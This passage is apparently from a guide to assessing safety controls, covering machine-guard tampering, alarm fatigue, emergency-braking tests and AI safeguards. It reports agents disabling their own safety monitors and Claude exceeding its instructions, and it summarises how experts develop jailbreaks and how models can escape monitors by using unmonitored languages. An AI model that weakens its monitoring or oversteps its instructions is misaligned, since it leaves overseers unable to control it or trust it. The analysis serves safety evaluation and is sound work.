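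Defeating a safety device took about 12 minutes on average. In 69 per cent of cases, people who had defeated a device for one kind of work left it defeated when the machine returned to automatic running, so a bypass for a rare job can remove protection all year. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger from the tampering at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute this difference partly to experience, because an operator who has worked without a guard a thousand times and never been hurt has learned not to expect harm.

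DGUV's research institute ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022, this time in all industries. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports answers from 839 people, mostly safety professionals, recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media advertisements. The respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines (10 per cent permanently and 17.2 per cent temporarily), though individual answers varied widely.

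The older survey counted devices in metalworking and the newer one machines in every industry, so the difference between 37 and 27 per cent does not establish that tampering fell. For wood and metal companies alone, the English version of the newer survey gives 39.6 per cent of machines, but the German original, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6 per cent, so one of them probably contains a typing error. Better evidence of a decline is that 57 per cent of respondents thought tampering had become less common over ten years, while 19 per cent thought it had increased.

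The newer survey supports the idea that people tamper with safeguards because the safeguards hinder their work. Respondents most often named fault-finding (63 per cent), setting up (52 per cent) and repair (51 per cent) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards, all of which require a worker to see or reach the moving parts. About 45 per cent said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked doors, compared with 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Part of that difference could also be because door switches are easier to defeat.

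Managers also seem to influence tampering. Where a superior had known of tampering, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and 36.8 per cent reported an accident caused by tampering, against 17.9 per cent. Tolerant managers may well encourage tampering, but company size explains part of the pattern, since small companies had both more tolerance and more tampering. Managers also have more chances to notice tampering where it is common.

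### How far to trust the estimates

Both German surveys relied on expert opinion rather than a count of guards in a random sample of factories. Apfeld and colleagues considered a full count, but the metal sector alone had about 133,000 companies. The experts' estimates could be too high, because safety specialists spend much of their time on problem machines and people who care about tampering are more likely to answer a survey about it. They could also be too low, because operators can usually undo a bypass quickly, so a specialist who announces a visit may see a fully guarded machine. The estimate of "about a quarter to a third" is an informed opinion, and the evidence doesn't allow a more precise one.

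The injury figure is less reliable. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks, links the second survey to about 10,000 injuries a year. But the survey asked only whether tampering had ever caused an accident or near accident, and 25.7 per cent of respondents reported an accident, so the answers can't produce an annual total. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) estimates "several thousand" accidents a year, based on experts' belief that tampering causes a good quarter of machine accidents.

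Haghighi's thesis cites a British review of accidents on computer-controlled machine tools. The review linked 11 of 23 accidents in one database and 15 of 20 in another to tampering with interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when its guard opens. In two of the earlier reviews in the thesis, 40 per cent and 16 per cent of accidents involved removed or defeated safeguards. These shares don't show how much more dangerous a machine becomes without its guard, because nobody knows how many hours similar machines ran unguarded without an accident.

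The British work also included a two-year project on why operators of these machines defeat interlocks. The trade news item *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013) summarises it. Operators, supervisors and managers all considered the practice normal. Operators did it mainly to set up the machine, check a new program and remove metal chips or rough edges. They accepted that interlocks were necessary for safety, but found some standard guards unusable, often because they couldn't see the cutting or because an unusually shaped part didn't fit. Some thought the guards were meant to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. The researchers interviewed a small sample from small and medium-sized companies, so the findings are better evidence of why operators defeat interlocks than of how often they do. The motives closely match the German ones.

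### Assessing the incentive

A designer can look for these motives before anyone bypasses a guard. DGUV's research institute developed a method that rates the incentive to bypass a guard during each task, and has turned it into a web app for use beside the machine. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION describes a similar procedure with a checklist of 11 common incentives.

The assessor first lists the machine's operating modes, such as automatic running, setting up and cleaning, and then the tasks in each mode. For each task, the assessor asks whether a worker can do it with the guard working and, if so, what the worker would gain without the guard in time, effort, visibility or product quality. The answers for an invented milling machine might look like this.

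| Task | Possible with the guard working? | Gain from bypassing it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making parts automatically | Yes | None | Low |
| Clearing chips | Yes, after a full stop | 3 minutes, eight times a shift | High |
| Checking the first cut of a new part | Barely, through a scratched window | Fewer spoiled parts | High |
| Aligning a moving tool | No | The job gets done | Very high |

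Each stop to clear chips takes only three minutes, but the stops add up to 24 minutes a shift. If this bypass takes 12 minutes to set up, the German average, the operator recovers that time by the fourth stop. The aligning task may come up only twice a year, but it needs attention first because the worker has no legitimate way to do it on this machine.

Based on the table, a chip conveyor would remove most of the stops, a tougher window would restore the view, and a setup mode could let the tool move slowly while the operator holds down a switch. IBF Solutions recommends reducing the incentive first, then making the guard harder to defeat and tampering easier to detect. Starting with the tamper-proof switch would make the guard harder to bypass, but the operator would still have the same 24 minutes to gain. According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, a machine with a high incentive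 for tampering counts as unsafe, and companies must not operate it.

Designers can easily misjudge how a job is really done, so DGUV recommends involving the future operators in the check. There is less evidence that the ratings predict behaviour. Haghighi built a version for machines already in use, which sorts the probability of bypassing into four levels. Five safety practitioners tried it on 18 machines and 37 activities in four Quebec companies and reported 82 per cent satisfaction. This shows that practitioners find the tool useful, but a test of its predictions would compare its ratings with what operators later did.

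### Alarms that people stop answering

People can defeat an alarm by ignoring it, because an alarm protects nobody unless someone responds. Listeners lose a little time to each false alarm and learn that they didn't need to respond. In hospitals, where monitors sound for loose sensors as well as heart problems, this is known as alarm fatigue.

Suppose a nurse hears 200 alarms in a shift and two of them need action. Checking the other 198 for one minute each would take more than three hours, so the nurse has to ignore or delay some. This may be a sensible choice given the alarms so far, but the nurse may still miss an alarm that needs action.

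An alarm's protection is therefore the chance that it sounds when there is danger multiplied by the chance that someone responds in time. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of emergencies but gets a prompt response to only half of its alarms protects about 50 per cent of patients. One that detects 90 per cent and gets a prompt response to nine in ten alarms protects 81 per cent. Comparing detection rates alone would favour the first monitor, even though it protects fewer patients. To measure the response, an assessor can trigger a realistic test alarm without warning during ordinary work and record what people do, preferably both early and late in a shift.

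### Approval prompts in coding agents

AI companies have run into the same problem with permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command, so the user was the safety control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of the prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

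Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more informative. Plans come up less often and take some thought, but they also give people more to disagree with.

Anthropic tested attention directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

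These testers had no project of their own to lose, so real users might be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Alarm fatigue could explain the decline, but so could a difference between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even if real users rejected three times as many of these commands, they would still approve more than half.

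Other users had removed the control altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at least once chosen that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The share of machines with defeated safeguards in the German survey was similar, though probably by coincidence.

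Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. A classifier reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because the control now interrupts people only after repeated blocks, they have much less reason to switch it off.

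In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring the testers' approval for every command as well would therefore have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

The classifier did less well in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. It missed 17 per cent of them, though with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Usually it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, but the agent normally has to retry only once after a false block, and the user is unaffected.

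Agents can also weaken a control. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. Anthropic's classifier has default rules against disabling logs and against an agent changing its own permissions. An incentive assessment for an agent should therefore cover the agent's tasks as well as the user's, and identify which would be quicker or easier with the monitoring off.

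Auto mode adds protection for people who had switched off all the checks, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was arguably a step backwards for people who read every command. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are more likely to do this carefully if they haven't already clicked through fifty routine prompts that day.

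## Testing a control under different conditions

A control that nobody bypasses can still fail when conditions change. A camera that detects a pedestrian at noon may miss the same person at midnight, and a gas detector that works in still air may miss a leak on a windy day. To find such weaknesses, an assessor lists the conditions the control must work in, tests it in a well-chosen set of them, and reports the worst result alongside the average.

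### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which a control is supposed to work. For a gas detector on an oil platform, it might cover temperatures from −20 to 40 °C, winds of up to 25 metres per second and a lens partly covered in salt. Without a written envelope, nobody can tell whether a detector that failed a test was tested within the conditions it was designed for or outside them.

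The envelope should cover the conditions in which people will use the control, even those in which it works badly. A manufacturer that tests first and writes the envelope afterwards can leave out every condition in which the control failed. For example, a carmaker may warn in the manual that emergency braking doesn't reliably detect pedestrians in the dark. The warning is useful to drivers, but pedestrians will still cross roads at night, and the danger to them is part of the residual risk.

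Next, the assessor lists what can vary within the envelope. This includes the surroundings, the demand on the control (a leak can be large or small, and a pedestrian can walk, run or stand still) and the control's own state, such as a low battery. The assessor then needs a measurable requirement that the control should meet throughout the envelope. Sklet gives the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres of water a minute.

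If the pump is for fighting fires, it has to deliver that water during a fire. The fire may burn through the pump's power cable, and an emergency shutdown that cuts the electricity to prevent sparks would also stop an electric pump. A monthly test in a cool pump room with the power on would not reveal either problem. Sklet notes that engineers may have to check this kind of robustness against several accident scenarios. For the pump, these could include a fire in the pump room, a fire elsewhere that cuts the power, and an explosion that breaks the pipes. In place of a real platform fire, engineers can heat the cable in a furnace, cut the power during a pump test and calculate what a blast would do to the pipes.

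### Choosing which combinations to test

Conditions can interact, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 81 for four conditions with three settings each to 729 for six. Engineers often use pairwise testing, which includes every pair of settings at least once and needs only nine well-chosen tests in the four-condition case. Those tests would include darkness together with rain, but they could miss a failure that occurs only with darkness, rain and a person in a dark coat. The assessor should also test combinations that accident records suggest are dangerous, and the most extreme conditions the control is meant to handle.

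Automatic emergency braking shows why combinations of conditions matter. It uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. Each car approached a mannequin on a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints. They also varied the street lighting (none, 10 lux or 20 lux) and the side of the road the mannequin came from.

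The testers used 24 combinations of conditions with low-beam headlights and two with high beams. They ran up to three trials of each combination, but stopped early when a car clearly did or didn't respond. This reduced the total from a possible 234 trials to 167.

On an unlit road with low beams, the Honda CR-V did not slow down for the mannequin in plain black or for the one with reflective strips. With street lighting, it slowed down for the mannequin in black but still not for the one with strips. Testers who changed only one condition at a time would not have tried the strips under street lights, and would have concluded that lighting helps and the strips make no difference. Kidd and Spivey find the Honda's failure to slow down for the strips worrying because road workers and emergency crews wear similar ones, though usually on fluorescent clothing, which the study did not test.

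The cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of all trials. But the rate was 84 per cent for the Honda, 88 per cent for the Mazda and 2 per cent for the Subaru, so the average does not describe any of them.

### Emergency braking by day and by night

Emergency braking also prevents some kinds of real crash much better than others. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined equipment records from nine manufacturers with police crash reports from 16 US states. Cars with emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front, but only 9 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The reduction in crashes with the vehicle in front rose from 46 per cent for the 2015–2017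 models to 52 per cent for the 2021–2023 models.

The records showed whether a car left the factory with the system, but not whether the driver had switched it off. The figures therefore reflect any protection lost because drivers did so.

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) summarises an earlier study that found a larger benefit for pedestrians. The study covered nearly 1,500 crashes involving 2017–2020 models, and cars with pedestrian braking had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes. The researchers had enough detail on about 650 of the crashes to separate the conditions.

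| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Night, unlit road | None found |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | None found |
| Car turning | None found |

The study had so few crashes in each group that it could have missed a small benefit on unlit roads. Even so, the result matters because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). If braking prevents no deaths on unlit roads at night and a third of the deaths elsewhere, it prevents at most about 22 per cent of all pedestrian deaths. The figure is probably lower because many of the other deaths happen on fast roads.

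Track tests help explain the pattern. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues analysed 5,894 trials of 212 vehicles in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (2024). They estimated that the average system could stop in time at speeds below 67 km/h (42 mph) by day or with high beams at night, but only below 49 km/h (30 mph) at night with low beams. Traffic on a road with a 50 mph limit often exceeds both speeds. Both estimates are optimistic because the analysis left out trials in which the brakes never activated.

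A control can also give steady results because it performs poorly in every condition. When IIHS tested eight small SUVs in the dark, the Volkswagen Taos did about as well as it had by day because it relied on radar alone, but its daytime performance had been the worst of the eight.

The motoring organisation AAA tested newer cars for its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Each car approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h, five times in each condition. The table shows how often it avoided a collision.

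| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 90% | 95% | 60% | 65% |

In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of the same four models hit the mannequin every time at night, so 60 per cent is a large improvement. The averages also suggest that high-visibility clothing helps a little at night. For the Accord, however, the clothing was associated with a complete failure to detect the mannequin, so the average benefit does not apply to a road worker in front of that car.

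AAA also recorded whether the emergency braking activated. In daytime tests with the mannequin in ordinary clothes, the Tesla's emergency braking never did. The car avoided three collisions only because it slows down by itself when the driver releases the accelerator. If AAA had counted only collisions, it would have credited the emergency braking with preventing those three.

The average failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a braking system fails in 1 per cent of emergencies by day, 2 per cent on lit roads at night and 40 per cent on unlit roads at night. In a city where those conditions account for 60, 35 and 5 per cent of emergencies, it fails in 3.3 per cent of them. In a rural area where the shares are 60, 10 and 30 per cent, the same system fails in 12.8 per cent. If the assessor publishes the rate for each condition, people in both places can work out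 their own average.

### How the US rule changed

Manufacturers tend to design for the conditions in published tests. In 2019, IIHS began requiring a good score in its daytime pedestrian test for its safety awards. At the time, pedestrian braking was available on three in five of the vehicles it tested, and one in five earned the top rating. Two years later, it was available on nearly nine in ten, and nearly half of the systems tested earned the top rating. The daytime test did not require cars to detect pedestrians in the dark, and IIHS has since added a night test. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may similarly encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin instead of the variety of real pedestrians.

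The first industry-wide commitment in the United States was also undemanding. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit emergency braking to nearly all their vehicles. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both (IIHS, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). The carmakers have now fulfilled the commitment, and many current systems do far better than it required.

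IIHS petitioned the government in March 2022 for a rule that would cover pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA issued one in May 2024, described in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). New cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, where a car has about six times as much kinetic energy as at 25 mph. They must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

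After carmakers objected to its automatic emergency braking rule, NHTSA granted parts of their petitions in November 2024 but left the rule largely the same (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). An industry group then challenged the rule in court, and that case is on hold. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests showed that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

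The rule covers the conditions in which many people die, but current cars don't reliably meet it. The 2016 commitment was easier to meet but didn't cover those conditions. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking, which is sensible because a manufacturer could make a system detect more pedestrians in the dark by making it brake for more shadows.

### What a clean test record proves

A control can pass a few tests and still be unreliable. The Toyota Camry avoided the mannequin in all five night trials in which the mannequin wore ordinary clothing. If the car's true failure rate were 45 per cent, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all five.

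If a control fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, an assessor therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

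Under this rule, showing that a system meets the upper limits for the safety integrity levels described earlier would take about 30 failure-free trials for level 1, 300 for level 2, 3,000 for level 3 and 30,000 for level 4. Running 30,000 fire tests on one pump is impractical, so for the higher levels engineers rely heavily on failure records for individual parts and on analysis of the design.

If the control fails once in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials, rather than the 3,000 needed with no failures. The assessor can't discard the failed trial as bad luck and count only the next 3,000. If engineers fix the fault, the count starts again because they have changed the control.

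The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the control. Three thousand daytime trials without a failure don't show whether the control works at night. Even a random sample can miss a rare condition. If a control always fails in a condition that makes up 1 in 1,000 demands, 3,000 random trials will include that condition three times on average, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they won't include it at all. An assessor who already suspects the condition can test it directly and find the failure in a few trials.

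Bounding the failure rate separately for each condition takes many trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of Kidd and Spivey's 26 combinations would take 78,000 trials per car without a failure. Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials per combination, which was enough to find large weaknesses but not to show that a car was reliable.

### When two controls fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two controls, as in the voting table earlier, gives their joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. In that case, two controls that each fail 1 per cent of the time would both fail 0.01 per cent of the time. But one cause, such as a power cut or a design fault, can disable several controls at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

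Suppose two controls each fail 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of each control's failures come from a shared cause. That cause disables both controls 0.1 per cent of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9 per cent for each control, coincide by chance about 0.008 per cent of the time (0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081). Both controls therefore fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, nearly 11 times the 0.01 per cent expected if all their failures were independent.

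Adding a third control with the same shared cause of failure barely helps, because all three still fail together about 0.1 per cent of the time. Keeping two controls but reducing the shared fraction of failures from a tenth to a fiftieth helps much more. Both then fail together about 0.03 per cent of the time, even though each control is no more reliable than before. A platform with two electric fire pumps on one cable would usually gain more from replacing one with a diesel pump than from adding a third electric one.

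Controls can also fail together without sharing any parts, because the same conditions are hard for both. For example, two cameras might each miss 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 9.1 per cent at night. If a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night, each camera misses 1 per cent overall. Even if the cameras' errors are independent within each condition, both miss the same pedestrian about 0.083 per cent of the time, roughly eight times the rate found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all of those joint failures happen at night. An assessor can't detect this from the overall failure rates alone, so testers should run the two controls together in the worst conditions and count how often both fail.

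AI safeguards that developers present as separate layers may fail under the same conditions. A model trained to refuse harmful requests and a filter that checks its answers may have learned from similar examples, mostly in the same few languages. If both do badly in another language, multiplying their average failure rates will make the pair look much safer than it is.

### AI safeguards across subjects, languages and uses

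An assessor can also state an operating envelope for an AI safeguard, using conditions including the language, the length of the conversation, the subject, and whether the model only answers questions or works as an agent with access to files and tools. Ten languages, three lengths, ten subjects and two kinds of use give 600 combinations, and 3,000 trials of each makes 1.8 million. That many trials would be impractical for cars but is feasible for software. Making the trials realistic is harder, because requests written by researchers or generated by another AI model may not resemble what people send.

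The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides some of the best public evidence on how protection varies. Experts at the institute, a government body, pose as attackers and try to obtain answers that a model's safeguards should block. They measure how long it takes to develop an attack that works reliably across a range of harmful requests. They have found such an attack for every system tested, but the time needed varied greatly.

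| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two subjects | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Two kinds of access | 20 minutes (anyone can download the model) | 5 hours (the company runs the model) |

Protection also differed widely between companies. For the same kind of biological request, an attack took 30 minutes to succeed on one recent model and more than ten times as long on another. Protection could be uneven even within one subject, and models answered some harmful requests without any attack.

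The institute thinks that these differences come mostly from how much work developers put into their safeguards and where they apply them. It also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to protect, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests. A test result for biological weapons therefore doesn't show how well safeguards work against fraud, for example.

An assessor also cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition on AI agent security. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. A capable model can be harder to protect if it can use a language that its monitoring system cannot. An assessor should therefore test the model and its monitor together in every language the model can use.

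There is less public data on how the length of a conversation affects safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where some effects of safety training could weaken. A test made up of single questions would not detect this weakening.

Filters cover the subjects their developers list, whereas developers hope that training a model to behave well will carry over to situations nobody thought of, though it may do so only partly. Training a model on cases like those in a test could raise its score on that test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, much as an automatic braking system designed around one mannequin could fail to detect real pedestrians.

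To test whether a control works under different conditions, an assessor should keep some test situations from the people who train the model. Those situations should differ from the training cases in kind as well as in wording.

### Weather and opponents

Most of this method transfers to AI safeguards, but averages become unreliable when someone is trying to defeat the control. An engineer can measure how often each driving condition occurs and weight the failure rates accordingly, because nights don't become more common when a car brakes badly in the dark. An attacker who finds a condition where a safeguard is weak will use it again and again. The weights then depend on where the safeguard is weak, and the overall failure rate moves from the average towards the worst case.

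A filter that rarely fails can still let a persistent attacker through. Suppose that it fails on 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests. An attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. By the rule of three, an assessor would also need 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt will usually need fewer attempts than one who guesses.

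Random trials can also miss a weakness altogether. If a filter fails on only one in a billion possible requests, a million random trials have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no failures. But an attacker who finds a request that works can share it, and it may then work every time for everyone who uses it.

The AI Security Institute's comparison of two models shows why effort is a better measure than success rate. Experts needed 10 minutes to develop an attack on the older model and over 7 hours to develop one on the newer model, so the newer safeguards made the work take about 40 times as long. The success rates barely reflect this improvement, since the attacks succeeded on 98 per cent of harmful requests to the older model and 89 per cent to the newer one. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than the experts did.

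Hours of effort are also a limited measure because they depend partly on what is already public. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the newer model required a new attack. Once someone publishes a new attack, others may need only minutes to repeat it until the company fixes the weakness. Test reports should therefore include the testers' skill and access, whether they used public knowledge, and how quickly the company detected and stopped the attack.

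If a team finds no failures in 40 hours, the result shows only that 40 hours were not enough for that team. The rule of three can't give an upper bound on the failure rate here, because the team's attempts are not random draws from what other attackers will try.

An opponent can also cause several safeguards to fail together. The institute reports that its successful attacks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In those cases, any layers meant to back each other up had all failed on the same requests. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made the risk look far smaller than it was.

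Machine operators who defeat safety guards fall between weather and attackers as a threat to a control. They look for a way around it, but they aren't trying to cause harm. Each operator also has to tamper with a particular machine, whereas an attack on an AI model can work for everyone who uses the same service.

Averages are the right measure for failures that nobody is trying to cause. If a filter wrongly blocks nurses who write in Portuguese, or an agent misunderstands an instruction late in a long task, random samples of real use can show how often it happens. An assessor of a chatbot therefore needs a random sample to see how the safeguards treat ordinary users, and skilled attackers to test how well they resist deliberate misuse.

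## Testing whether a control keeps working over time

The tests described so far show how a control performs on the day they are run. It may perform worse a year later because parts have worn out, people use the system differently or developers have updated the software. An assessor therefore has to work out how long a good result stays valid and what should trigger a new test.

### Failures that stay hidden

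A shutdown valve on a fuel tank may stay open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it rusts in place in March and isn't needed until November, the tank is unprotected for eight months, though nothing looks wrong. Engineers call this a hidden or undetected failure. The opposite failure, a spurious trip, is obvious at once because the valve closes when it shouldn't. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British safety regulator, explains that built-in diagnostics reveal some dangerous failures. Engineers find the rest with periodic proof tests, which reveal faults before the control is needed.

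Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the usual formula for how much protection this gives. Suppose that hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour and that engineers test the control every τ hours. At time t after a test, the chance that the control has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance is zero just after a test and rises in almost a straight line to λτ just before the next one. If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, the probability of failure on demand is the average height of that line:

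average probability = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

If the valve has 2 failures per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.0088, or about one demand in 114. Testing it every two years instead raises that probability to 0.0175, or about one demand in 57, which lowers the valve from safety integrity level 2 to level 1.

A valve with this failure rate lasts about 57 years on average before a hidden failure. An engineer who tests one valve every year could go a whole career without finding a failure and conclude that the tests are a waste of money. A site with 25 such valves should find a failed one about every two years, so pooled records are a much better check on the assumed failure rate than records from a single valve.

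The formula also requires each test to find every hidden fault. HSE gives several reasons why tests often don't. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Other parts can't be tested while the plant is running, or can be tested only by exposing workers to high pressure or toxic material. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, shows that if a test finds a share c of the faults and the rest remain until an overhaul after T hours, the average becomes cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2.

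| Testing | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Every year, finds all faults | 0.0088 |
| Every two years, finds all faults | 0.0175 |
| Every year, finds 90% of faults; the rest last ten years | 0.0166 |
| Every six months, finds 90% of faults; the rest last ten years | 0.0127 |
| Every year, finds 99% of faults; the rest last ten years | 0.0095 |

When yearly tests find 90 per cent of faults, the 10 per cent they miss account for more than half of the risk. Improving the tests therefore reduces risk more than running them twice as often.

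Closing a valve completely often stops the plant, and restarting it carries its own risks, so engineers sometimes close the valve by only 15 or 20 per cent to check whether it is stuck. If a monthly partial test finds 60 per cent of hidden faults and a yearly full test finds the rest, the average probability that the valve fails when needed falls from 0.0088 to 0.0039. A company could instead keep the probability at 0.0088 and save money by continuing the monthly partial tests but doing a full test only about every 2.4 years.

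When two valves back each other up, the timing of their tests matters. If engineers test both on the same day, the chance that both are broken is highest just before the next test. This chance averages (λτ)²/3, where λ is each valve's failure rate and τ is the time between its tests. That is a third higher than the product of their separate averages. Testing the valves six months apart lowers the average chance that both are broken by more than a third without adding any tests.

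### The switch at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. *Buncefield*, the Competent Authority's official account of the underlying causes, describes how two controls failed.

The tank had a gauge that sent fuel-level readings to the control room. At 03:05, the reading stopped rising although the tank was still filling. All three alarms depended on that reading, so none sounded. An independent switch higher in the tank should have closed the valves automatically, but it didn't work either. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time of the explosion, shortly after 06:01.

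The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and at other times called in the maintenance contractor. They didn't log every failure, the contractor never properly identified the cause, and the operations manager didn't know how often it happened. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, adds that the gauge system could have warned staff when a tank's level did not move as planned, but this function was not set up correctly for the tank.

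Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever, which simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. They then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because lowering it any further disabled the switch. The lower position was useful only on switches that detect low fuel levels. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. Without it, the lever could stay in the disabling position after a test or fall into it. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warns that such a switch can appear to work when tested but fail in normal use.

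Formulas like λτ/2 assume that a test resembles a real demand, introduces no faults and leaves the control as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen call these assumptions unrealistic, but realistic enough in some cases. They were badly wrong at Buncefield. If one test in twenty left a switch disabled until the next test, this would add about 0.05 to the probability of failure on demand, nearly six times the 0.0088 from hidden faults. Testing more often wouldn't reduce the 0.05, because each test would have the same chance of leaving the switch disabled.

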